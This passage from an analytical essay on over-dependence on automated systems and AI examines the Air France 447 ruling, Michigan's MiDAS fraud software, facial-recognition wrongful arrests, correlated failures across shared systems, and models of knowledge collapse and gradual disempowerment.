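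The Paris Court of Appeal reversed that verdict on 21 May 2026 and convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. It held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each 225,000 euros, the maximum. The court found that Airbus had underestimated the sensor problem and failed to inform airlines properly, and that Air France had failed to train and inform its crews. The presiding judge said nothing could be held against the pilots, who had done what their abilities allowed. Both companies said they would appeal to France's highest court, according to dpa-AFX's *French Court Rules Air France And Airbus Guilty In 2009 Plane Crash* (2026).

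If the appeal court is right, the pilots' poor response resulted from decisions the companies had made years earlier. How well pilots can serve as a fallback depends on how well they have been trained for that kind of emergency.

### Michigan's fraud software

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to decide which claimants had committed fraud. Its designers meant it to work without human oversight, according to Bridge Michigan. By August 2015, when the agency stopped the automatic findings, MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that officials checked some of these cases and found that 93 percent of the fraud findings were wrong.

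The Associated Press (2017) points out that the 93 percent figure comes from an early, partial review and covers only decisions the computer made. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives a later, fuller count, covering 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed.

| Who decided | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
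|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% (about 34,200) |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% (about 9,900) |

A reversal didn't always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. The agency said that most of these people had received benefits they should not have had but had not intended to deceive anyone. The fraud finding was still a serious error, because an accusation of fraud brought heavy penalties. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) describes innocent people fined tens of thousands of dollars.

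One cause was a crude rule that took the wages employers reported for a whole quarter and spread them evenly over its weeks. Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter. The rule turns her $6,500 into $500 a week for all 13 weeks, so she appears to have hidden eight weeks of wages. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment insurance agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72 percent of the reversals up to that point to this practice. Staff had taken part in those cases, but their involvement helped little when they applied the same rule as the computer.

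The error rate may have been lower in cases with an investigator because investigators caught mistakes, or because the computer sent them a different kind of case. Either way, a 44 percent error rate is far too high for accusations of fraud.

These errors were easy to notice, unlike the Patriot crew's. A woman who knows when she lost her job can see that the accusation is false if someone explains it to her. But state auditors found in 2016 that the agency had not properly told people why it was accusing them. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that many therefore could not appeal in time, and that among those who did, judges upheld the fraud finding in only 8 percent of cases. Some accusations concerned claims from as far back as 2007, according to Government Technology, and few people keep their payslips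 that long.

The number of cases made these problems worse. The backlog of appeals exceeded 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The state also had little financial reason to look for mistakes. Its fund of penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and Michigan Public reports that legislators took $10 million from it to help balance the budget.

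The agency could do without automatic findings, since trained staff took over all fraud decisions in August 2015. It had a working fallback for almost two years before using it, so MiDAS is a case of over-reliance by managers more than of dependence.

### Arrests after facial-recognition matches

American police use facial recognition to find suspects. An officer uploads a picture, often from a security camera, and the software returns the most similar faces in a database. It can return matches even if the culprit's photograph isn't in the database.

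In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Facial recognition software had matched a blurred video image to an old driving licence photograph of him. Police had then shown a set of photographs to a security contractor, who picked out Williams, although she had seen the thief only on the same video. He spent about 30 hours in custody, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

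The contractor's choice was not independent confirmation, although it looked like it. To use invented figures, suppose a database holds ten million photographs and one person in a million closely resembles the thief. The software can then find about ten innocent lookalikes. A witness who sees one of them in a line-up will naturally think he looks like the thief, because the software chose him for that resemblance. Radiologists made the same kind of mistake when they treated an AI's reading of an X-ray as new evidence.

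In January 2025, The Washington Post identified eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. It found that police could probably have cleared most of them with ordinary detective work, such as checking alibis or comparing tattoos. It also found that 15 police departments had arrested suspects based on a match, with no independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In Detroit in 2023, police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the woman on the video showed no sign of pregnancy.

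Later cases look similar. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams (no relation to Robert) after a match and held him for more than two days. The New York Times reported that he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described, and that his phone's location data put him 12 miles away. That July, officers arrested Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. She spent more than five months in jail before bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.

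Anyone who looked could easily have noticed these errors, and detectives could fall back on ordinary police work, which they still knew how to do. The wrongly arrested people could contest the accusation, but some had to do so from a cell and without knowing that software had picked them out, which police departments often don't disclose. In most of these cases, detectives relied too heavily on the software even though they had the time and skill to check its results.

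Nobody knows how common such arrests are, because there is no national record of searches. The few known errors could be a tiny fraction of the number of successful matches, or many more errors could have gone undiscovered because the suspect pleaded guilty or had no alibi. A 2024 settlement with Robert Williams bars Detroit police from arresting someone based only on a match, or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

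### Two ways for safeguards to fail

No single condition fully explains all four failures.

| Condition | Patriot | Air France 447 | MiDAS | Facial recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors hard to notice | Yes | Partly: alarms sounded, but the crew missed the stall | Not for most claimants | Not if police checked |
| Fast or irreversible | Yes | Yes | No | Partly: time in jail |
| No working fallback | Yes | Yes, for this crew | No | No |
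| No way to contest | Yes | Passengers had none | Largely | Partly |
| One error at scale | Partly | Partly: the same sensors on other aircraft | Yes | Little evidence |

In the two military and aviation cases, people had minutes at most and lacked the skills or information they needed. In the Michigan and police cases, there was plenty of time and a fallback, but the people who knew about the error couldn't get anyone to act on it. These two groups of cases need different remedies. Better training for claims staff would not have helped a claimant who never learned what the agency accused her of, and a right of appeal would not help a pilot with a missile approaching.

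Only the fast cases clearly support premise 3 as a claim about dependence. Patriot's operators can't intercept ballistic missiles by hand, and the Air France crew could not handle the aircraft without the autopilot in those conditions. The slow cases show that over-reliance can make high-stakes settings dangerous even when the institution could go back to doing the work itself.

These four disasters can show how the five conditions lead to harm, but not how often they do. Writers choose cases like these because they went wrong, and investigators look for causes only after an accident. A fair test would compare the harm in many automated settings, with and without the five conditions. Nobody appears to have done this.

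### Why lifts are different

Dependence alone does not make a setting hazardous. Attendants used to drive lifts by hand, and very few people could do so now. A resident of the 40th floor relies every day on an automatic lift that nobody supervises. In a 2013 report for a US construction-safety centre, Michael McCann put deaths from lifts and escalators at about 30 a year nationwide, and almost half of the victims were people working on or near the equipment.

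Lifts avoid nearly all five conditions. When a lift fails, it usually stops, and the passengers notice. In the 1850s Elisha Otis demonstrated a brake that grips the guide rails if the rope breaks, so the cabin stops even after a severe fault. Anyone stuck between floors can press an alarm button and wait for a technician, and everyone else can take the stairs. A pilot can't stop an aircraft in mid-air to work out what is wrong.

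A wheelchair user on the 20th floor is worse off in a fire than her neighbours, because many buildings take lifts out of service and she can't use the stairs. By the definition of over-dependence, she is over-dependent on the lift and they aren't, although they all use the same one. She needs another way out, such as a protected evacuation lift. Teaching residents to operate the ordinary lift by hand wouldn't help her.

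Lifts aren't a perfect comparison, because they also make very few errors. Their low death rate is therefore partly due to a low error rate, the first factor in the formula, and we can't tell from lifts alone how much the other factors contribute. Lifts make few errors because their task is simple enough for engineers to list most of the ways they can fail and prepare for each one. Nobody can write such a list for current AI systems.

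### Do failures of simple rules tell us about AI?

Only the facial-recognition cases involve machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples. People wrote the rules that Patriot used to classify missiles, the rules that switched off the Airbus autopilot, and the wage averaging behind many of Michigan's accusations. Modern AI might have avoided some of these mistakes. For example, a system that had learned from thousands of flights might recognise a descending Tornado better than one that relied on a broad list of missile characteristics.

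That would lower the error rate, but the second, third and fourth conditions depend little on how the software works, so they apply to AI almost unchanged. A crew with one minute to decide gets no extra time if a neural network, rather than a rule, produced the symbol on the screen. With either kind of software, a claimant can't appeal against a decision if nobody tells her the reason for it.

The first condition may get worse. Horowitz and colleagues note that rule-based systems often do badly in situations their designers didn't foresee, and that neural networks have further weaknesses, such as images that lead them to give a wrong answer with high confidence. The networks' errors are also harder to trace. Once Michigan's officials understood the averaging rule, they could explain most of their reversals to date, but a detective who asks why the software picked out a particular stranger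 may learn only that the two faces received a high similarity score.

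## When many institutions rely on the same system

Dependence that does little damage in one institution can become a large-scale hazard when many institutions share a system and fail together. Michigan's fraud software falsely accused tens of thousands of people, but the harm was limited to one state. If all fifty states had bought the software, claimants across the country would have faced the same false accusations in the same years.

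### The arithmetic of failing together

Suppose 100 hospitals use software to read emergency scans, and each has a 1 percent chance of losing it on a given day. On average, one hospital a day loses its software. That average is the same whether each hospital runs a separate system or all 100 share one that stops everywhere at once.

| | Separate systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
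| Chance that no hospital fails | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | about 1 in 13 million | 1% |

With separate systems, the chance that exactly ten of the 100 hospitals fail on the same day is the number of ways to pick ten out of 100 (about 17 trillion) times 0.01¹⁰ × 0.99⁹⁰, or about 7 in 100 million. Including the chances of eleven or more failures raises this to about 1 in 13 million, or one such day in 36,000 years. With the shared system, ten or more hospitals fail together about once every 100 days. Someone who watched the shared system for a month would have a 74 percent chance of seeing no failure.

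Ten failures on one day are worse than ten spread over a year because hospitals back one another up. If one of 100 hospitals loses its software, the other 99 can each take about 1 percent more urgent scans, but if all 100 lose it at once, none of them can take the others' patients.

Even a small chance of a shared fault greatly raises the risk of mass failure. If each of 100 hospitals has a 0.9 percent chance each day of a fault of its own, and there is a 0.1 percent chance each day of a shared fault that stops them all, a mass failure happens about once every 1,000 days, or slightly less than three years.

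A shared system can still be the better choice if it is reliable enough. Suppose it fails on only one day in 10,000, cutting the average number of failures a hundredfold. Separate systems would then be safer only if losing all 100 hospitals at once did more than 100 times as much harm as 100 separate failures. That is unlikely for routine mammograms, which can wait a week, but quite possible for stroke patients if neighbouring hospitals can handle a single failure with almost no harm.

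### One provider goes down

Institutions can fail together when their shared provider goes down, when their different AI models make the same mistakes, or when their automated systems react to one another.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. These were less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many crashed machines couldn't download the correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time.

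Jeffrey Tully and colleagues (2025) found signs of disruption during the 2024 CrowdStrike outage at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they could measure. CrowdStrike objected that they had not confirmed which hospitals used its software. Six days after the outage, the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2024) reported "tremendous progress" in restoring critical systems. Financial losses were about $5.4 billion, according to a Canadian regulators' report cited in Wealth Professional's *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*.

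The update had nothing to do with dependence on AI, and hospital staff still knew how to treat patients without the computers. A hospital whose doctors could no longer read scans would have had much more trouble treating patients.

A fault at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other organisations, caused a similar outage on 20 October 2025. According to Amazon's published account, one copy of a program that maintains internet addresses for a database service installed an outdated list of addresses, and another copy deleted it, which left the service with no addresses. The software couldn't repair this, so engineers had to fix it. The database came back after about three hours, but knock-on faults lasted most of the day. The outage affected customers including Lloyds Bank and the messaging service Signal.

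A month later, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, made both ChatGPT and Claude unavailable to many users for several hours. An office that kept Claude as its fallback for ChatGPT could have lost both, because OpenAI and Anthropic, though rivals, both relied on Cloudflare. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, describes a similar problem in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). Some technology companies supply both AI models and the infrastructure that runs them, so a bank can't tell how independent its suppliers are just by counting them.

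### Different models make the same mistakes

Models from unrelated suppliers may still make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared language models' answers on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

| Question set | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
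|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, and more accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions they both got wrong.

This matters if a hospital uses one model to check another. Suppose a doctor reviews only the cases where the two models disagree. She would see two-thirds of the cases where both are wrong if each model chose at random among three wrong answers, but only 40 percent at the Helm rate.

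Random guessing is a weak comparison, though, because people also tend to make the same mistakes. Most who get the bat-and-ball puzzle wrong, for example, say 10 cents. The answer key can also be wrong. Aryo Gema and colleagues (2024) estimated that about 6.5 percent of the questions in MMLU, the collection behind the Helm set, contain errors. If two models both answer such a question correctly, they may be marked as making the same mistake, and this would happen most often with accurate models. The best models' mistakes are therefore probably less alike than they look. Kim and colleagues did not measure how often two doctors or two recruiters make the same mistake, so we can't tell from their figures whether replacing people with several AI models makes errors more alike.

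A simulation tested how shared judgments would affect job applicants. Twenty language models from 2024 rated real CVs, and each simulated employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently, 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview (0.75 to the power of 20). When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job.

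### Automated systems react to one another

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The fall briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, according to *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026). US regulators traced much of the fall to an investment firm's program that was selling $4.1 billion worth of futures, contracts whose value follows a share index. The program sold at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster.

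In one 14-second period, the high-speed traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The exchange's computer then paused trading for five seconds, and the futures price began to recover. Prosecutors later also blamed a London trader, Navinder Sarao, who had placed large orders he meant to cancel.

The selling program worked as its users intended, so testing it in isolation would not have revealed the danger. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* makes the same point about regulation, arguing that firms' collective behaviour can threaten the financial system even when each firm manages its own risks well.

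Language models may react in similar ways. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* describes simulated markets in which some traders were language models. When the models received misleading information, the market's tracking error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone, because the models failed together. Using models from more providers did not remove the main cause. Real traders can adapt and real markets have safeguards, so the effect could be larger or smaller outside a simulation.

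In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that AI agents responding to similar information could amplify price swings and cash shortages, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The Bank has also begun simulations focused on herding, in which AI systems all sell at once and deepen a fall in prices, as Reuters reports in *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

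These are warnings about what could happen. In October 2025 the FSB found that financial firms apparently made only limited use of generative AI in critical functions, but few of the authorities it surveyed collected data on whether AI was making markets move together. These findings may already be out of date. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) predicts that the risks will probably grow, "potentially rapidly", as firms use more advanced AI.

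### How a more accurate algorithm can make decisions worse

A shared algorithm can cause harm even without malfunctioning. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that companies can make worse decisions overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each company's own staff. In their model, companies hire in random order, and each takes the candidate it ranks highest among those still available.

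An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Two companies each want to hire one of three candidates, one outstanding and two equally ordinary. Each company's staff rank the outstanding candidate first 60 percent of the time, second 20 percent and last 20 percent, independently of the other company. A program ranks her first 70 percent of the time, second 15 percent and last 15 percent.

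If both companies rely on their staff, the company that hires first picks her 60 percent of the time. In the other 40 percent of cases, it hires an ordinary candidate, and the second company chooses between her and the remaining one. The second company's staff rank her first 60 percent of the time and second 20 percent of the time. In half of the cases where they rank her second, the first company has already hired the person they ranked above her, so the second company chooses her 70 percent of the time. Seventy percent of the 40 percent is 28 percent of all cases, so one of the companies hires her 88 percent of the time.

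If both use the program, the second company simply gets the program's next choice. Neither company hires her when the program ranks her last, so her chance of a job is 85 percent. Each company's own chance of getting her depends on what both do:

| | Other company uses its staff | Other company uses the program |
|---|---|---|
| This company uses its staff | 44% | 40.5% |
| This company uses the program | 50.5% | 42.5% |

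Each company does better with the program, whatever the other does, so both buy it and end up with a 42.5 percent chance instead of 44. The program is more accurate, but the second company no longer assesses the candidates independently.

The loss may be very small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, with three companies and four candidates, the average value of a hire falls from about 0.552 to 0.551 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another, total value falls by about 4 percent. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) analyses a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. Raghavan has since become more cautious about the wider case against shared algorithms. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan doubt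 that sharing algorithms makes the same people more likely to lose out everywhere.

The result also depends on competition for the same candidates. Hospitals don't compete for correct diagnoses, so if they all adopt a more accurate scan reader and follow its readings, they will get more scans right on average. But a patient who seeks a second opinion at another hospital won't get an independent reading if both hospitals use the same software.

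### What central control can fix

Defenders of shared systems can reply that one system is easier to test, repair and monitor than a hundred. Showing that a system's error rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without an error. Few hospitals could collect that many alone, but 100 hospitals using the same system would need only 300 each. And when one hospital discovers a fault, the supplier can correct it for all of them.

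Central repair can also spread a fault. CrowdStrike's update made its software try to read a 21st value from a list of 20, and a bug in the company's automatic checker let the update through. CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages. If a supplier serving 100 hospitals updates five of them a day before the rest, a fault that appears immediately stops five hospitals instead of 100, but the other 95 wait a day longer for an urgent security fix. Better AI is likely to require financial firms to update their software more often, and each update risks disruption, according to the Bank of England's July assessment, described in Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026).

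Monitoring also requires someone with the power to do it. British regulators can supervise technology companies that the financial system depends on, but only after the Treasury has designated those companies. In April 2026 the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that these powers were "sitting unused", according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). The government said it expected to make the first designations that year.

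Central control is most useful against errors that a supplier can find in its own product. It helps less when the danger comes from how products interact, because no single supplier can see how its trading program, for example, will interact with everyone else's.

### Could such failures become catastrophic?

No known failure of this kind has caused a catastrophe as Saeri and colleagues define it, such as a million deaths or lasting losses above $100 billion. The estimated losses from the CrowdStrike outage were about an eighteenth of that. Paper losses in the flash crash exceeded $100 billion, but only for minutes.

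There is good evidence that one fault can stop thousands of institutions within hours, and that automated traders can drive a market down together. There is also good evidence that AI models share errors, at least on exam questions. The claim that shared errors in AI systems could cause mass deaths or a lasting financial crisis is conjecture. For that to happen, many institutions would have to use AI for critical work, the failure would have to last or do irreversible damage, and their fallbacks would have to fail too. Each of these is possible, but nobody has a sound estimate of how likely they are to happen together.

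An AI failure could last longer if people have lost the skills to take over. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which institutions that have all adopted similar AI can't easily go back, because human judgment has worsened since they adopted it. Suppose a bank's analysts were right 80 percent of the time when it replaced them with a program that was right 85 percent of the time. If the program's accuracy later falls to 75 percent, the bank should bring the analysts back if they are still as accurate as before. If they are now right only 70 percent of the time, it does better to keep the failing program. The model assumes that people lose skill this way, but the evidence that experts do is still weak.

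## How dependence could harm later generations

Premise 4 claims that later generations will inherit the danger, which requires something to pass it from one generation to the next. The bank's analysts will all have retired in forty years, so their lost skill can't by itself harm anyone born after that. Whether children learn to assess a loan or read a scan depends on someone teaching them.

### Four routes from one generation to the next

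Dependence could outlast the people who chose it if nobody trains new experts or keeps shared knowledge up to date, if institutions reorganize around the system, or if people lose the influence needed to change course.

Experts pass on much of what they know without writing it down. A trainee lawyer learns when to settle a case by working beside someone who knows. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models what happens when machines take over trainees' routine work. Suppose the best lawyer in a city takes four trainees, and all of them become as good as she is. Once software does half of the routine work, she takes only two, and the other two train under a weaker lawyer who previously couldn't afford any. Every trainee still has a job, and the city's firms get more done. But half of the next generation learned from the weaker lawyer and will later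 train others. In the model, this can lower growth and the total income of present and future generations.

The trainees would pay to stay with the best lawyer, but they have no money, can't borrow against skills they don't have yet, and can't take a wage below zero. But if the software lets the best lawyer handle many more cases, she may take more trainees than before. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the pessimistic case better, because junior workers' employment has done relatively badly in occupations exposed to AI. The model's result depends on whom the displaced juniors end up working for, which nobody has tracked yet.

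The best evidence on shared knowledge comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) found that activity there fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites where ChatGPT was less available or less useful. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) points out that programmers may be working through the same problems in private chats and company wikis. If so, the knowledge still exists, but future beginners won't be able to look it up.

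Adding AI-generated text to the shared record could also degrade it. When developers train a model on text that earlier models wrote, its output can become less varied and less accurate, which researchers call model collapse. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which model collapse can make society worse off, depending on how severe it is and how strong people's incentives are to work without AI.

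Institutions can hand down a system that few people understand. In April 2020 New Jersey's governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959, because the state's decades-old computers were struggling with unemployment claims. This was ordinary software, and the state could still find people who knew the language. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that much more capable AI could similarly weaken an institution's own judgment with each decision that bypasses people. This is a prediction about the world around 2049, so there is no direct evidence for it yet.

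Evidence on loss of influence is also scarce. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found that fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions. That is reassuring about individual users, but a society could lose influence in ways that would not show up in any single conversation.

People can sometimes recover knowledge they have lost. Around 2000, the US nuclear weapons agency decided that it needed more Fogbank, a secret material it had last made in the 1980s. According to a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office, the agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Engineers spent years re-creating Fogbank. Their first attempts went wrong partly because the old process had relied on an impurity whose importance the original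 makers hadn't recognised. AI played no part in this, but the case supports the claim in premise 4 that some lost abilities are hard to rebuild. It also shows that rebuilding them is sometimes possible, at least for a government willing to pay.

### A model in which better advice makes people worse off

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, give the most detailed account of how shared knowledge could run down. In their model, a good decision takes both general and personal knowledge. A doctor, for example, needs general knowledge of how a disease works and personal knowledge about the patient in front of her. Personal knowledge is useless without general knowledge, because someone who knows no medicine can't interpret a list of symptoms.

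Let *X* be the precision of the community's general knowledge and *Y* the precision of the doctor's knowledge about her patient. *P(X)* and *P(Y)* are the chances that each is accurate enough. In the simplest version, her payoff is

*payoff = P(X) × P(Y) − cost of effort*

She learns about the patient by making an effort, and AI advice adds to what she learns:

*Y = what she knows anyway + what she learns by effort + accuracy of the AI's advice*

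*P(Y)* rises more and more slowly as *Y* grows. Good advice therefore leaves less for effort to add, so she makes less of it.

Her effort also has a side effect. While working out a difficult case, she may discover something that helps other doctors, and this becomes part of the general knowledge that the next generation starts with. She bears the whole cost of the effort but gets almost none of this benefit, so she ignores it when deciding how hard to work. Meanwhile, general knowledge goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear. From one generation to the next, it changes like this:

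*1/X (next generation) = 1/(X + everyone's contributions) + drift*

*X* is the precision of general knowledge, so 1/*X* is the uncertainty. People's contributions reduce this uncertainty, and drift increases it. In the basic model, more accurate AI advice leads people to put in less effort, and because AI contributes nothing to *X*, general knowledge eventually declines.

The table gives the long-run results for one set of invented values. The first column is the chance that someone who makes no effort at all gets the personal part right. (In the paper's notation, the values are α = 2, λ_I = 4, λ_G × I = 25, Σ² = 0.25, σ⁻² = 0.5, Δ_G = 0 and Δ_X = 1.)

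| Personal part right with no effort | General part right | Personal part right | Both right | Payoff after cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% (no AI) | 92% | 84% | 77% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 90% | 89% | 81% | 0.78 |
| 90% | 88% | 93% | 82% | 0.81 |
| 95% | 84% | 96% | 81% | 0.81 |
| 99% | 70% | 99% | 69% | 0.69 |
| 99.9% | 41% | 99.9% | 41% | 0.41 |

Moderately accurate AI makes people better off, because they make better decisions with less work. Going from 95 to 99 percent makes them worse off. The personal part improves by about 3 percentage points, but the general part gets worse by about 15. A small increase in accuracy changes welfare by

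*P(X) × direct gain in P(Y) − P(Y) × fall in P(X)*

As advice becomes more accurate, further improvements help less because there is less left to improve, and the loss of general knowledge does more harm because each remaining bit matters more. Acemoglu and colleagues prove, under a technical condition, that welfare in their model rises with accuracy up to some level and then falls. They conclude that a temporary moratorium on such advice, followed by a cap on its accuracy, could make people better off. No individual can fix the problem, since a doctor who refuses the advice has more work and makes almost no difference to general knowledge.

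### When general knowledge disappears

In the table, general knowledge shrinks but never reaches zero. Acemoglu and colleagues show that it can collapse to zero and stay there only if the elasticity of effort is above 4. This elasticity measures how sharply people cut back their effort when the reward for it falls. At an elasticity of 4, people make about 4 percent less effort when the reward falls by 1 percent.

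To see why, suppose that general knowledge is already very scarce and then halves. Keeping it at the new level takes only a quarter of the earlier effort, but the reward for effort also drops, to about 71 percent of what it was. With an elasticity of 2, people make half as much effort as before, which is more than enough, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, they make only an eighth as much, which is less than the quarter needed, so knowledge and the reward for effort both shrink further.

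A community with such elastic effort can still keep its general knowledge if it starts with enough. More accurate AI raises the amount it needs to start with. Above a certain threshold of accuracy, general knowledge disappears however much there was at the start, and everyone is left with excellent personal advice that they can't use. Better sharing raises the threshold, but slowly. To withstand AI that is twice as precise, a large community would need roughly the square of its number of people, such as a million instead of a thousand.

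Nobody has measured the elasticity of learning effort. An elasticity of four would be very high compared with most estimates of how people's working hours respond to pay, which are below 1, although pupils who can use a chatbot for a boring essay may respond more sharply. Kallel and El Louadi expect doctors, lawyers and engineers to keep learning because of licences, liability and their reputations. The Stone Center, the MIT research centre that published the model, says in its summary, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), that AI would erode knowledge but not eliminate it in professions with mandatory training. High-stakes professions are therefore among the least likely to suffer a complete collapse of knowledge.

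### Robbins's grandmothers

Everyone in the model is alike and lives for a single period, and nobody produces general knowledge except as a by-product. Hollis Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that human societies have never worked like this. She cites the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes and colleagues, who found that about a third of the adult women in every population studied, including hunter-gatherers, are past childbearing age and still productive. These women help keep younger relatives alive and pass on what they have learned over decades. Robbins argues that senior experts sustain general knowledge in a similar way. In her view, they don't work for the private reward that AI advice takes away, so better advice gives them no reason to stop.

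Acemoglu and colleagues already include something that behaves the same way in their equations. In one extension of their model, AI steadily produces some general knowledge of its own, which keeps general knowledge from ever reaching zero. But that knowledge still falls as the AI's advice gets more accurate.

Suppose we add Robbins's experts to the example above, and they supply about a tenth of what everyone together contributed before AI. With the most accurate AI in the table, people then get the general part right 79 percent of the time instead of 41 percent. Their payoff is 0.79, compared with 0.71 if nobody used AI. Less accurate AI would raise the payoff to about 0.83, so the model's main result still holds. But using very accurate AI is no longer worse than having none.

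The weakness in this reply is that experts need years of practice before they can correct an AI. A senior pathologist can do it because she spent her twenties looking at slides, and if today's trainees don't do that, there may be nobody like her in thirty years. Robbins's experts can therefore prevent a collapse only if people keep training their successors, and in Ide's pessimistic case the supply of successors shrinks. Robbins wants organisations to create posts in which experienced practitioners check and correct what AI produces.

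Other assumptions matter at least as much:

| Assumption | If it is false |
|---|---|
| AI adds no general knowledge | General knowledge could grow as AI improves |
| AI advice is useless to people without general knowledge | People could follow the advice and still decide well |
| The elasticity of effort is above 4 | Knowledge declines but doesn't collapse |
| Nobody produces general knowledge for its own sake | Knowledge never reaches zero |

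Kallel and El Louadi consider the first assumption the most vulnerable. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has already added to biologists' knowledge. They also argue that AI can make discoveries easier to share, for example by helping a doctor turn an unusual case into a published report, and that people may spend the time they save on harder problems. The second assumption fits a doctor who must explain the risks of an operation to a patient better than one who only has to approve the right drug. If AI could supply both kinds of knowledge, people could decide well without having either themselves, and the model would no longer predict a loss. People would then be in danger if the AI failed, because they would depend on it completely.

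### Gradual disempowerment

A society could lose control over its future even if it kept all its knowledge. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures have stayed in line with human interests only because they needed people to take part. For example, a government has a reason to keep people healthy and educated because it needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI can do their work more cheaply, that reason weakens. Companies and ministries that insist on human staff fall behind those that don't, so even managers who dislike the trend have to follow it.

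People might notice this and still be unable to stop it, because the pressures reinforce one another. For example, voters could ask the state to restrain AI companies, but a state that gets most of its revenue from those companies has more reason to listen to them than to voters. Governments that rely on oil revenue are a rough comparison, since they depend less on taxing people's work. Political scientists still disagree about whether oil makes governments less democratic, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

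People can depend on AI without being disempowered. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A city that lets software run its traffic lights but can change the rules or the supplier has lost very little influence.

The best objection to the argument is probably the one Jedlička (2026) makes in *Why do we need social singularity?*, that the feedback in such scenarios only ever makes things worse, as if society would slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. But people organise and fight back. Michigan stopped its automatic fraud findings in less than two years, and Robert Williams's lawsuit led to limits on how Detroit's police use facial recognition. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, note that societies typically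 adapt to the risks of new technology over time. In Britain, for example, collisions between cars and pedestrians rose and later fell, and speed limits and road safety campaigns helped to reduce deaths.

People's past success in resisting is a good reason not to treat gradual disempowerment as a forecast, but they succeeded when they were still needed. A strike works because the employer loses money while the workers are away, and it wouldn't worry an employer who could run the factory without them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, resistance gets harder as AI takes over more work, so past successes are better evidence about the early stages than the later ones.

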